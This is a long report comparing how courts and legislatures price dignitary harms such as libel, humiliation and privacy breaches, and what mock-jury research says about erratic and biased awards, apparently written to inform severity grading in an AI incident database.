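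Warby therefore turned to the guidelines for personal injury, which set out conventional awards for pain, suffering and the loss of things a person used to be able to do, up to a maximum of £493,000. A moderate brain injury with permanent effects on memory, concentration and the ability to work was worth £52,550 to £110,720, and the loss of sight in one eye with reduced vision in the other £78,040 to £129,330. An award of £90,000 fell within both ranges, and Warby thought it considerably more than the case required. The new figure is below both ranges and about 9% of the maximum.

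A supplement to a media law textbook from Oxford University Press quotes a 2012 ruling in which Lord Judge, then Lord Chief Justice, said there could be no precise correlation between injuries and libels. He used the injury figures only to test whether a libel award was reasonable. The same supplement puts the libel ceiling at about £350,000 in 2021. An award of £90,000 was about 26% of the ceiling that year, but only 18% by the time of Warby's judgment. Libel awards from different years should be adjusted for the rising ceiling before they are compared, or the older cases will look milder than they were.

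The comparison with injuries also depends on a moral judgement that Warby did not defend at length. He said libel awards should not be, or appear to be, "wholly out of kilter" with injury awards. Most people would probably agree that one night of false accusation, largely corrected within days, is less bad than losing an eye. It is harder to say whether permanent blindness in one eye is worse than being suspected of child abuse by one's town for life, and the guidelines cannot be used to answer that question.

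A strength of the English method is that judges give reasons for their awards. Collins Rice listed her factors, so the appeal judges could see that she had counted press coverage in the wrong direction. A severity grade with a written justification could be corrected in the same way. The method's weakness is that each new award relies on earlier ones, so if judges have undervalued a type of humiliation for thirty years, a judge who follows them will undervalue it again.

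### Open jury discretion

In an American defamation trial, the jury usually sets the award without a table of bands or a list of previous awards. Under the traditional rule, jurors can award presumed damages, a sum for the injury that a statement of that kind would ordinarily cause, without evidence that the claimant suffered harm. The rule exists because lost esteem is hard to prove. People who stop inviting an acquaintance to dinner rarely explain why, and a hospital that rejects a surgeon because of a false report may never mention the report.

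Jurors can misuse a presumed sum to punish a speaker they dislike. The US Supreme Court limited the use of presumed sums in *Gertz v Robert Welch* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man whom a police officer had killed. A magazine falsely described Gertz as a communist and implied that he had a criminal record.

Under *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), a public official suing for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true (Kennedy, 2026, *Kai Spears*). In *Gertz* the Court later allowed private people to win compensation without meeting this test, but only for "actual injury". They still had to meet it to win presumed damages or punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer on top of compensation.

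In *Gertz*, the Court defined actual injury broadly, to include damage to reputation and standing in the community, humiliation and mental suffering. The claimant needs evidence that such harm occurred but does not have to prove its dollar value. The Court restricted when a jury could award damages without such evidence, but it gave jurors no method for turning evidence of harm into a sum.

Its limits do not apply to every statement. In *Dun & Bradstreet v Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt, after a teenage employee confused the company with one of its former workers. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court let both awards stand because the report did not concern a public matter. The case closely resembles one in which a hospital's AI system confuses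 two surgeons, because the error is careless, very few people see it and the subject does not interest the wider public. In many states a jury could presume that such a report had done harm, though some states have abolished presumed damages.

Under these rules, a claimant can recover more money for the same harm if the publisher was more to blame. When a newspaper carelessly publishes a false story about a public matter, a private claimant has to prove injury. If the paper knew the story was false, the jury can presume injury and add punitive damages.

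Awards can reach millions of dollars. In March 2023 *The New York Times* wrongly reported that Kai Spears, a basketball player at the University of Alabama, was at the scene of a fatal shooting, as a passenger in a car. In August 2026 a federal jury of eight awarded him $9.25 million after a nine-day trial, according to Fortune's *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026). The newspaper called the error an honest mistake and said the evidence supported neither the verdict nor the award.

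BirminghamWatch's *The UA journalism professor vs. The New York Times* puts the punitive part of the award at $7.5 million, which leaves $1.75 million in compensation. On 31 August the trial judge, Annemarie Carney Axon, reduced the total to $4.75 million because the punitive figure was too high, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the New York Times lost a defamation trial* (2026). If the compensation stayed the same, about $3 million of the reduced award is still punitive.

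It would be wrong to set the $9.25 million beside the £45,000 in *Blake v Fox* and conclude that Spears suffered far more.

| | Blake and Seymour | Spears |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Each man was a paedophile | He was in a car at a fatal shooting |
| Time until deletion or correction | Less than a day | 79 days |
| Who set the original sum | A judge, with written reasons | A jury |
| Compensation | £45,000 each, after appeal | $1.75 million |
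| Punishment | None | $7.5 million, later about $3 million |

Even the compensation figures are not on the same scale. The American one is more than twenty times as large, yet the accusation against Spears was arguably less grave. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in harm. The *Times* took 79 days to correct its story, and Spears said that fans at games called him a murderer. But an English judge could not have awarded $1.75 million for any libel, because the ceiling is £493,000. Besides libel, Spears had sued for being placed in a false light, a form of invasion of privacy.

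American juries sometimes receive a method for pricing lost reputation. In 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an $83.3 million award to the writer E. Jean Carroll for defamatory statements Donald Trump made in 2019, rejecting his argument that the sum was excessive. The award consisted of $65 million in punitive damages, $7.3 million for Carroll's emotional and other harm, and $11 million for a campaign to repair her reputation. An expert witness had estimated how many people saw the statements and were inclined to believe them, and how much it would cost to reach those people with corrections.

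The cost of restoring someone's standing gives jurors something to calculate, but it depends heavily on the size of the audience and the price of publicity. If a whole village believes a false accusation against a teacher, reaching everyone could cost no more than a leaflet through every door, and the teacher might still have to move away.

The case for juries is that they bring the views of ordinary people to a question on which lawyers have no special expertise, and that they see the claimant in person. But jurors don't explain the sums they award. An appeal court could identify three errors in Collins Rice's reasoning, while a court reviewing the Spears verdict can't know whether the jury thought his distress was worth $1 million or $100,000. Experiments with mock jurors have also found that people who agree about how bad a wrong was still choose very different sums.

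### Sums and caps fixed by statute

A legislature can avoid this unpredictability by writing the figure into the law. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates the collection of fingerprints, face scans and similar data, lets people claim $1,000 from a company that violates their rights negligently and $5,000 from one that does so intentionally or recklessly. If they can prove a larger loss, they can claim that instead. The Supreme Court of Illinois decided in *Rosenbach v Six Flags* (2019) that claimants need not show any harm beyond the violation.

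People can obtain such a sum without describing their humiliation in court, and a company can work out its potential bill in advance. But the sum is almost useless as evidence of severity, because the increase from $1,000 to $5,000 depends on the company's state of mind. A person who was deeply upset by a careless scan therefore receives less than one who barely noticed a deliberate scan.

The size of an award can then depend more on the number of violations than on the harm. In *Cothron v White Castle* (2023), the same court held that a claim arose each time White Castle, a restaurant chain, scanned a worker's fingerprint. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that a person scanned repeatedly by the same method can receive only one award.

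The DEFIANCE Act, a US bill on sexual deepfakes, would set a much larger fixed sum. The Senate passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. A person depicted in a sexual deepfake without consent could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The lower figure matches the one in a 2022 federal law on real intimate images, which implies that a convincing fake is as serious a wrong as the disclosure of a genuine photograph.

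Fixed sums of this kind allow comparisons between categories of wrong, but not between cases within a category. By choosing $150,000 for a sexual deepfake when Illinois had chosen $1,000 for a careless fingerprint scan, the senators expressed the view that the deepfake is worse, although the sums also have to deter wrongdoers and make it worthwhile to hire a lawyer. But a nurse whose colleagues recognise a fake and support her would receive the same $150,000 as one whose colleagues believe it and drive her from her job.

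A cap lets the court choose the amount up to a limit. In Texas, the cap applies to punitive damages. A jury there awarded more than $49 million to two parents of a child who died in the Sandy Hook school shooting, in a case against the broadcaster Alex Jones, who had claimed that the massacre was a hoax. Fortune (2026) reports that a state appeal court left their compensation of more than $4.1 million intact but cut the punitive damages from over $45 million to $1.5 million, because state law allowed only $750,000 for each parent. This reduced the total by nearly nine-tenths without changing the court's valuation of the harm.

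Australia instead caps compensation for the harm itself. The uniform defamation laws that its states and territories adopted from 2005 originally limited damages for non-financial loss to A$250,000. The limit rises each year with earnings and had passed A$450,000 by 2024.

Australian courts and legislators have had to decide what such a limit means. It could be a cut-off, where the court values the harm freely and then reduces any higher figure to the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and a court values three libels at 60, 150 and 300. The claimants receive 60, 100 and 100, so the second and third get the same award for unequal harm. Alternatively, the court could reserve 100 for the worst libel imaginable and place every other case below it in proportion. The three awards would then differ, but the claimant with the mildest libel would receive less than 60.

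Before 2021, several Australian courts treated the cap on damages as a cut-off and did not apply it at all when the defendant's behaviour had made the harm worse. In 2018 an appeal court in Victoria awarded the actor Rebel Wilson A$600,000, well above the cap at the time, over magazine articles that portrayed her as a serial liar. Most states and territories have since amended their laws to reserve the maximum for the most serious cases, and courts there award any extra sum for the defendant's aggravating conduct separately. The amended approach is the better model for a severity scale, because a top level that covers everything above a certain point can't distinguish a grave case from an extreme one.

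### Small awards under EU data protection law

Many AI incidents that harm a person's dignity also involve the misuse of personal data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for "non-material damage", which includes distress. Courts had to decide whether the distress must reach a minimum level before it could be compensated.

In the leading case, Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. It linked one man to a party he disliked, and he claimed €1,000 because he felt insulted and exposed. The company had not passed the label on to anyone, so his reputation was intact and the claim was about how he felt.

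In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation only if it caused damage, but that the damage need not be serious. English libel law, by contrast, requires a claimant to prove serious harm to reputation before receiving anything.

Without a threshold, courts need to set sums for very small harms. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a leak in which strangers had harvested the details of about 533 million Facebook users. It held that losing control over one's data is damage in itself, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate where nothing worse had followed. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 under a parallel regulation that binds the EU's own institutions. A login button on a European Commission website had sent his internet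 address to Facebook's owner, Meta, in the United States. Neither claimant had been humiliated, so these sums indicate the bottom of the range, not what a victim of a sexual deepfake might receive.

The Court of Justice also keeps blame out of the calculation more firmly than American courts do. Compensation under the GDPR is not meant to punish, and a company's degree of fault should not change the sum. In principle, these awards therefore reflect harm more purely than a jury verdict that includes a punishment. In the *Scalable Capital* cases of 2024, the court said that damage from a breach of personal data is not by its nature less significant than physical injury. An English judge can accept this and still compare a libel with a lost eye, but the ruling is a reason not to assume that bodily injury always ranks higher.

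A sum meant only to compensate for harm can be zero even when the harm was real. In another 2024 case, a Latvian consumer agency distributed a video in which a character imitated a well-known motoring journalist without his consent. The Court of Justice held that an apology can be sufficient compensation if it fully makes up for the damage. A grader who looked only at the money would record no harm to the journalist, although a court had found that the agency wronged him and owed him a remedy.

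## Why awards for similar wrongs differ so much

Differences in legal rules explain some of the variation in awards, but awards also vary widely under the same rules. *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book by Cass Sunstein, Reid Hastie and three colleagues, describes two identical claims against the carmaker BMW in Alabama. The same judge presided over both trials, but one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

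The two juries may have disagreed about how badly BMW had behaved, or they may have agreed about that but disagreed about how much money to award. A better scale might help if people differ only in how they turn a shared judgement into money, but no scale will make their grades agree if they disagree about the wrong itself.

### Shared outrage and scattered dollars

In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) tried to separate these explanations. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave them short descriptions of ten cases in which an injured customer sued a company. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in four of the cases, the severity of the injury, producing 28 versions in all. Each person judged one version of each case, assuming the company already had to pay $200,000 in compensation.

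Some respondents rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and others rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The rest named a sum in punitive damages.

The researchers then simulated juries. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They built 60 such sets of 28 verdicts for each question and measured the correlation between sets. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of verdicts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one set doesn't help predict the other.

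| What the jurors judged | Agreement, juries of 12 | Agreement, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Deserved punishment | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Punitive damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

These figures come from the 1997 working paper. The technical article that followed, *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), reports the same pattern, with substantial agreement on outrage and punishment but much more erratic dollar awards.

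The consensus held across social groups. When the researchers compared the average punishment ratings of men and women, of rich and poor, or of black, white and Hispanic respondents, the typical correlation was 0.99. Women were a little harsher than men, by about half a point on outrage, but they ranked the cases in almost the same order.

One case concerned Joan, a child who had swallowed a large quantity of allergy medicine. In the version with a large company and severe harm, the simulated juries' average punishment rating was 5.14 out of 6. The median punitive award was $2 million, but 95% of the simulated awards fell anywhere from $500,000 to $15 million. The company's lawyers could have predicted fairly well how severely a jury would want to punish it, but not whether the award would be closer to $500,000 or $15 million.

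### A scale with no agreed unit

Sunstein and colleagues took their explanation from laboratory work on perception. Suppose two people rate the loudness of tones, using any numbers they like. One rates the first tone 10 and a louder second tone 25, while the other rates them 200 and 500. Both rate the second tone two and a half times as loud as the first, but their numbers are far apart because they chose different starting points. Psychologists call an agreed starting point a modulus. If the experimenter announces that the first tone counts as 10, much of the disagreement disappears.

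Jurors who set punitive damages have no modulus, which is a reference amount tied to a known level of severity. The dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. One juror may consider $100,000 a severe punishment for a company, while another may consider $5 million severe. They can hold the same opinion of the defendant and still name sums fifty times apart. A scale from 0 to 6 leaves much less room for this because it has an upper limit and a description at each end.

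The punishment ratings predicted the community's dollar valuation of a case better than the dollar verdicts did. The researchers treated the median award of everyone who judged a case as that valuation. Its correlation was 0.77 with sets of punishment verdicts and 0.69 with sets of dollar verdicts. When the researchers converted punishment ratings into dollars with a formula, the results were closer to the community's valuation than the dollar juries' awards were in 25 of the 28 versions, and the typical error fell by more than half. The formula would probably do less well on new cases, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same ones.

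### What the jurors agreed about

The high agreement on outrage is less helpful for grading severity than it looks, because outrage is a judgement about the defendant's conduct. In the four cases where the researchers varied the injury, worse harm did not make the company's behaviour seem more outrageous, but it slightly raised the punishment ratings and increased the average award from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. If the editors of an incident database rated how outrageous each incident was, they might agree very closely, but their ratings would mostly measure blame.

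Dollar awards also depended on the size of the defendant company. They averaged about $1.01 million against large companies and about $526,000 against medium-sized ones, although company size did not significantly affect ratings of outrage or punishment. Jurors apparently wanted the penalty to hurt, which takes a larger sum when the company is richer. A grader who uses punitive awards to measure severity is therefore partly measuring the defendant's wealth.

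Ratings on bounded scales also depend on whether a case is judged alone or alongside others. Every respondent judged one case alone before seeing the rest, which let the researchers compare the two situations. Respondents rated serious cases lower and mild cases higher when they judged them alone. The effect was much smaller than the scatter in dollar amounts, but it matters for databases because editors usually grade incidents one at a time. An editor might give 2 out of 4 to an incident in which a chatbot invented a parking fine, then realise that it belongs at 1 after reading about a false accusation of child abuse.

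All ten cases involved an injured customer and a company, and none involved a lost reputation or sexual humiliation. Sunstein and colleagues said it was an open question whether the consensus would extend to sexual harassment or racial discrimination. They also found that respondents agreed more on the order of the cases than on the exact ratings. Respondents read brief summaries, heard no lawyers and did not discuss the cases with each other.

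Exxon paid for the research, which the researchers disclosed. It was then fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so it stood to gain from evidence that juries set such sums erratically. That is a reason to look closely at the design and at other researchers' findings, but it does not make the numbers wrong.

Some evidence comes from real cases closer to dignitary harm. Judy Shih and Sunstein studied all reported sexual harassment cases and could not connect either compensatory or punitive awards to any feature that might explain them. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, cites this result and a study of pain and suffering awards in which objective factors left as much as 40% unexplained. Neither finding shows whether people agreed about how serious the wrongs were, since real juries give only a sum.

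### What discussion does to the sums

Real jurors talk before they settle on an award, and Schkade and colleagues found that this deliberation made dollar awards less predictable. They put 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 juries, nearly all with six members, and gave each jury one of 15 injury cases. Jurors watched an actor read the case on video, wrote down a private judgement and then had half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. Each jury repeated the exercise for the same case, giving both a sum in dollars and a punishment rating from 0 to 8.

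Agreement between sets of verdicts, compared as before, was 0.69 for punishment ratings and only 0.24 for dollar awards. Discussion also moved verdicts away from what the members had thought beforehand, lowering punishment ratings a little in mild cases and raising them in serious ones. Psychologists call this group polarisation, the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further after talking.

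The effect was larger for dollar awards. In the five cases with the highest awards, juries typically awarded about five times as much as individuals had. In one of these cases, a seaman was injured when a container of molten sulphur failed, and the median award was $1.5 million among individuals and $10 million among juries.

In 21% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most punitive member had wanted before the discussion. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024), a later retrospective, puts the figure at 27%. In one of its examples, the jurors' individual figures ranged from $200,000 to $10 million, and the jury awarded $50 million.

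*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), the published version of the study, attributes the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. A juror who wants a higher award can say that the company would not notice a small sum, while one who wants a lower award may seem to be excusing the company's conduct.

This upward pressure also explains most of the added unpredictability. When people use an open-ended scale, their answers spread out as the average rises. Jury awards showed the same relation between average and spread as individual awards, which suggests that the discussions themselves were not especially chaotic.

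Juries that chose the same punishment rating still awarded very different amounts. Among those that chose a 4, labelled "substantial" on the scale, the middle 80% of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, and one jury awarded $100 million. Juries that agreed on a rating before discussing dollars were no more consistent than those that started with dollars.

### Whether real juries are erratic

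Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues (1997) found more order in real verdicts. Their paper, *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, analysed a year of jury trials in 45 of the most populous American counties. Juries rarely awarded punitive damages, but when they did, the amounts rose strongly with compensatory awards. The same relation appeared in 25 years of punitive awards from California and from Cook County, Illinois.

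The analysis used the logarithms of the awards, which keeps a handful of enormous awards from dominating the result. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase counts the same whether it is from $10,000 to $100,000 or from $1 million to $10 million.

Sunstein and colleagues agreed that awards are fairly predictable on this scale and saw no conflict with their own data. But they replied that the parties to a lawsuit "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". A company that might have to pay either $300,000 or $30 million for the same conduct gets little comfort from knowing that these sums are only two steps apart on a log scale.

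The deliberation study shows how much depends on this choice. Schkade and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers came from differences between the cases rather than between the people or juries who judged the same case.

| Measure | Individuals | Juries |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment rating | 34% | 53% |
| Dollars | 1% | 10% |
| Logarithm of dollars | 31% | 54% |

On the logarithmic scale, the dollar awards separated the cases about as well as the ratings did. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from a few huge awards, and the dollar figures still reflected which cases jurors thought were worse. A researcher with hundreds of awards could use logarithms to learn a fair amount about the cases' relative seriousness. A single award would still be a poor guide, because nearly half of the variation between juries is unexplained even on this scale, and a modest difference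 in logarithms can be a tenfold difference in money.

The relation that Eisenberg and colleagues found between compensatory and punitive awards is also less reassuring for dignitary harm than for physical injury. When a claimant has medical bills and lost wages, the jury can base the compensatory award on them, and a punitive award that follows it is somewhat more stable as a result. Humiliation has no market price, so when it is the only harm, the total could be arbitrary even if the punitive award closely follows the compensatory one.

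The US Supreme Court took up the argument in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), when it cut the punitive award for the oil spill from $2.5 billion to about $500 million. The Court acknowledged that empirical studies had undercut criticism of punitive damages, but it still worried that awards were unpredictable because the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was high and variable. In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) objected that the Court had taken this ratio from their research and misread it. They argued that the ratio looked erratic only because the Court had not allowed for the size of the compensatory award. When compensation is very small, even a modest punitive award produces a large ratio.

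In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson (2003) reviewed the book that collected the mock-jury studies. He accepted most of the experimental findings and called the effect of deliberation on awards a striking contribution, but he thought the book's conclusions went further than its data. He said it made too little use of evidence from real verdicts, which would have shown how large the problem was outside the laboratory. The book also judged juries by optimal deterrence, the idea that penalties should make companies take only precautions worth their cost. Feigenson objected that this left out retribution, another legitimate purpose of punitive damages, and that there is no reliable standard for calling an award excessive.

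The complaint about retribution applies less to the 1997 paper, which argues that the best reason for using juries is to learn how severely the community thinks a wrong deserves punishment. The point about real verdicts is stronger, because short case summaries with a fixed compensatory sum leave out much of what might lead real juries to similar figures. But unexplained variation is a problem even without a standard for the right amount. If two people suffer the same humiliation and one receives fifty times as much compensation as the other, at least one award is badly wrong.

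### Numbers that pull an award up or down

Jurors who do not know what a sum means tend to rely on any number they hear, an effect called anchoring. The claimant's own demand is an obvious anchor. In *The More You Ask For, The More You Get* (1996), Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein had mock jurors read about a woman who said that birth-control pills had given her ovarian cancer, and varied only the sum she asked for.

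| Sum requested | Average compensation, roughly |
|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
| $1 billion | $490,000 |

The effect levelled off for the largest requests, but even the absurd request for $1 billion did not hurt the claimant's case. Most of the difference in awards was unrelated to how much she had suffered.

Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne found a similar effect on punitive damages. The median award was $15 million when the claimant's lawyer suggested between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer suggested between $50 million and $150 million. Awards were also higher when the claimant came from the jurors' own community.

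A legal limit can act as an anchor too. Jennifer Robbennolt and Christina Studebaker gave mock jurors different caps on punitive damages, and higher caps led to larger and more varied awards. A legislature that sets a high cap to restrain juries may therefore raise some awards.

Sunstein and colleagues point out that anchors can make awards more predictable while making them arbitrary in another way. If every claimant's lawyer asked for $5 million, juries might agree much more closely, but only because they had all heard the same number. Their awards would be more reliable but no more valid. The first report on an incident could anchor a database editor in the same way if its headline gives the sum the victim is suing for.

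### From a sense of severity to a number

Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna, in *To Dollars from Sense* (2011), explain more fully how jurors arrive at a figure. They argue that people rely mainly on gist, the simple meaning they take from information, and much less on exact quantities. A juror first decides whether the claimant deserves any money. If so, the juror roughly judges whether the injury calls for a low, medium or high award, then looks for a number that feels that size.

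Turning a judgment of severity into a dollar amount is difficult because the same sum can feel different to different people. Two jurors might agree that a false accusation calls for a "high" award, but one who earns $25,000 a year might write down $100,000, while one who deals with commercial property might write down $2 million. This is close to the problem Sunstein and colleagues describe, that jurors have no modulus, or shared reference point for the dollar scale. The example suggests that giving jurors a figure that shows what a sum means in practice should help.

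In *From Meaning to Money* (2018), Hans, Reyna and Rebecca Helm asked 154 people to set damages for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. They varied whether the materials mentioned a number, how large it was and whether it meant anything in the context of the case. A large meaningful number raised awards and a small one lowered them. When the number was meaningless, its size did not significantly affect awards.

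This result is some evidence against the idea that any number will sway jurors. The claimant's demand may have so much influence because jurors treat it as information about what the case is worth. But the study had only 154 participants, so it could easily have missed a weak effect of meaningless numbers.

The amount of suffering people saw was linked to how much money they awarded, and their sense of whether the award should be low, medium or high fully accounted for that link. Awards that participants described as medium varied the most. Ratings on severity scales may well vary most in the middle too, where "moderate" gives a grader less guidance than "none" or "extreme".

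### Guidance that narrows the spread

Michael Saks and colleagues tested several ways of giving jurors a better sense of what sums mean, in *Reducing Variability in Civil Jury Awards* (1997). Mock jurors set damages for pain and suffering in cases with injuries of different severity. Some received no guidance. Others learned one of the following about awards for similar injuries:

- the average award
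- the range that contained 80% of awards
- both the average and the range
- the awards in four similar cases

According to Sunstein and colleagues, awards varied much less when people were given guidance, because each kind of guidance in effect supplied a modulus, a reference point for the scale. English judges already have something similar in the award bands for employment cases and the guidelines for injury cases.

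For dignitary harm, the four example cases can guide a juror better than an average. An average award for "false accusations" would be little help, because the category includes both an invented parking fine and an invented child abuse conviction. With examples, the juror can see what kind of accusation led to each sum and decide which one the new case most resembles. But the examples are easy to choose badly, and if all four come from the high end of the range, they will pull awards up just as a large demand does.

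Saks and colleagues also told some jurors only that the law capped awards at a certain amount. For the least severe injury, this made awards larger and more varied than giving no guidance. A cap doesn't indicate what a mild injury is worth, and some jurors may have taken the maximum as a hint.

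## How the victim's identity and status affect the valuation

Much of the variation in mock jurors' awards was noise, which could raise or lower any victim's award. But some kinds of victim regularly receive less than others for the same wrong. A legal rule may favour some victims, a judge or juror may take some people's suffering less seriously, and many victims never reach a court or a newspaper. Graders who rely on court awards or press reports can copy these biases without noticing.

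### Rules that favour some victims

Reputation law protects the standing a person already has. English courts consider the claimant's position when setting damages, and a defendant can reduce them by proving that the claimant already had a bad reputation. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a hospital director and a man with two old convictions for theft each stole from a charity. The director has more esteem to lose and would probably receive more in damages, although the other man may depend heavily on the little trust he has rebuilt. This fits Arbel's view that defamation law helps maintain the distribution of social status. American law partly offsets the advantage of prominence by making it harder for public officials to win defamation cases.

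Martha Chamallas and Jennifer Wriggins argue in *The Measure of Injury* (2010; reviewed in Bloom and Davies 2012) that the law has also undervalued some injuries because of who usually suffers them. In the nineteenth century, a husband could sue over his wife's adultery, but a wife could not sue over her husband's. When courts began to compensate women for emotional distress, some did so only for white women, whom they thought fragile, and regarded black women as "stoic and impervious to pain".

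A later case in the book shows how this can affect victims of degrading treatment. In Texas, a man secretly filmed himself having sex with his nineteen-year-old girlfriend and circulated the video. A jury awarded her damages for emotional distress, but in 1993 the state's Supreme Court overturned the award because the relationship had not created a legal duty of care. Chamallas and Wriggins object that the court ignored her gender, since a woman in her position is more likely than a man to be sexually harassed afterwards.

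The other case concerned the forced sterilisation of a black woman who already had six children. The court said that losing the chance of a seventh was "hardly something which would offend a reasonable sense of personal dignity". Its wording almost exactly matches the American Law Institute's test for offensive touching. A judge applying this seemingly objective test still has to decide what a reasonable person would find offensive, and this court seems to have thought that a mother of six would lose little by being sterilised. The court also stressed that three of her children were born outside marriage.

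When an injured person has no earnings history, American courts estimate the lost wages from statistical tables, and some of these tables differ by race or sex. A Jotwell review of the article *Valuing Black Lives* describes race-based tables as routine in such cases and says they lower the awards of black claimants. Another Jotwell review reports that courts often allow separate tables for race or sex, even in discrimination cases. According to a 2016 *Washington Post* analysis, a 20-year-old black woman would recover $1.24 million in future wages for an injury that would bring a white man of the same age and education $2.28 million. Chamallas and Wriggins recommend blended tables that combine the experience of men and women of all races. This bias will affect a severity grade if the grader bases it on the total award, including lost wages.

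### What caps do to different groups

A cap on general damages looks neutral because the same limit applies to everyone. Finley (2004), in *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform*, examined the effects of California's cap. In 1975 the state limited compensation for non-financial harm in medical malpractice cases to $250,000, and it has since raised that limit. Finley collected verdicts from 1992 to 2002 in which juries had awarded more than $250,000 for such harm. Her main comparison covers 131 adults with injuries that either sex can suffer.

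| | 67 women | 64 men |
|---|---|---|
| Non-financial share of the average award | 78% | 48% |
| Median award before the cap | $880,000 | $937,000 |
| Median award after the cap | $378,000 | $644,000 |
| Fall in the median | 57% | 31% |

Before the cap, the women's median award was 94% of the men's. After it, the figure was 59%.

In this sample, juries awarded women less than men for non-financial harm, about $959,000 on average compared with $1.13 million for men, although Finley writes that juries consistently award women more. The cap hurt women more because their awards included much less for lost earnings and medical costs, which the cap did not limit.

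The cap reduced awards more when the injury caused little financial loss. In 28 Californian cases of gynaecological malpractice, the median award fell from $826,000 to $300,000. When a child died, the cap cut the average award by 80%, compared with 11% when the child survived, because most of a survivor's award paid for future care. Finley also examined 36 Florida cases in which women sued over sexual assaults that someone's negligence had made possible. Non-financial harm made up 92% of the average award of about $865,000, and a $250,000 cap would remove nearly two-thirds of such an award. Of all her cases, these are probably the most similar to sexual deepfake cases, because the lasting injury is to the woman's sense of self and security.

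Finley's sample contains only awards above the cap, so the Californian figures measure how much the cap removes when it applies, not how often it applies to women or men. Some of her groups are also small, with only eight cases in which a child died. She had been an expert witness in challenges to damages laws in Maryland and Florida, and an endowment linked to a trial lawyers' association helped to fund the work. As with Exxon's funding of the jury studies, this is a reason to check the method. But the basic mechanism is hard to dispute, because a cap on one part of an award reduces the total proportionally more for people whose awards consist more of that part.

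The size of the gap varies. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *The Disparate Impact of “Tort Reform”* summarises research on the cap that Texas introduced in 2003. By 2009, total payouts had fallen almost equally for elderly claimants (80%) and other adults (78%). Bloom and Davies likewise point out that caps are hard on everyone.

Lawyers may also adapt to damages caps in ways that help some clients more than others. Sharkey argues in the *New York University Law Review* that where a cap limits non-financial damages, lawyers push harder for financial losses and juries award more for them. A surgeon with a large salary could recover some of the money lost to the cap this way, but a retired woman whose main injury was humiliation would have few financial losses to claim.

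### Changing only the victim

In real trials, black claimants have tended to receive less. *Do Black Injuries Matter?* (Cardi, Hans and Parks, 2020) cites evidence that black claimants in Cook County, Illinois, received about 74% as much as other claimants with the same injuries between 1959 and 1979. *Psychological and Structural Bias in Civil Jury Awards* (Girvan and Marek, 2016) studied verdicts from New York, Florida and Illinois between 2000 and 2010. Juries awarded black claimants less than white claimants for pain and suffering, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the financial loss. Awards for lost income and medical expenses, where jurors have less discretion, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

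This pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove it. Girvan and Marek had to infer each claimant's race from surnames and census data. Black and white claimants may also bring different kinds of cases. In Cook County, black claimants tended to sue black defendants, and the researchers there suspected that juries awarded less because those defendants had less money.

An experiment can keep the case the same and change only the victim. Cardi and colleagues gave 1,107 Americans a dozen short cases each and used first names to suggest the victim's race. In one case, the woman who slipped on spilled baby food in a grocery store was named either Allison or Aisha. Participants rated the award they would give on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", then named a sum in dollars.

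When the defendant was a business or a public body, the claimant's race made no overall difference to the ratings or the sums. These cases included a dismissal and a property rental, both involving alleged discrimination, which is closer to dignitary harm than a fall in a shop is. In the grocery case, Aisha received a higher average rating than Allison (2.95 against 2.68).

When one individual sued another, black claimants received smaller sums, a difference of about 13% based on the average log awards. The same people's five-point ratings of the same cases showed no significant gap. Cardi and colleagues suggest that race may affect what people regard as a "high" sum for a particular claimant. If so, a grader who uses a five-level scale and never names a sum would avoid some of the bias. But it would be risky to rely on this, because a 13% difference in money may be too small to show up on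 five levels.

Bias can also affect how serious the injury seems. *Biased Evaluation of Pain and Suffering Damages* (Gilboa and Kricheli-Katz, 2025) reports an experiment on head and knee injuries. Participants thought white victims suffered more than black victims from the same head injury. For both injuries, they awarded black men significantly less money than all other victims, but awarded black women no less than white women or white men. An average for all black victims would have understated the gap for black men and wrongly suggested that black women also received less.

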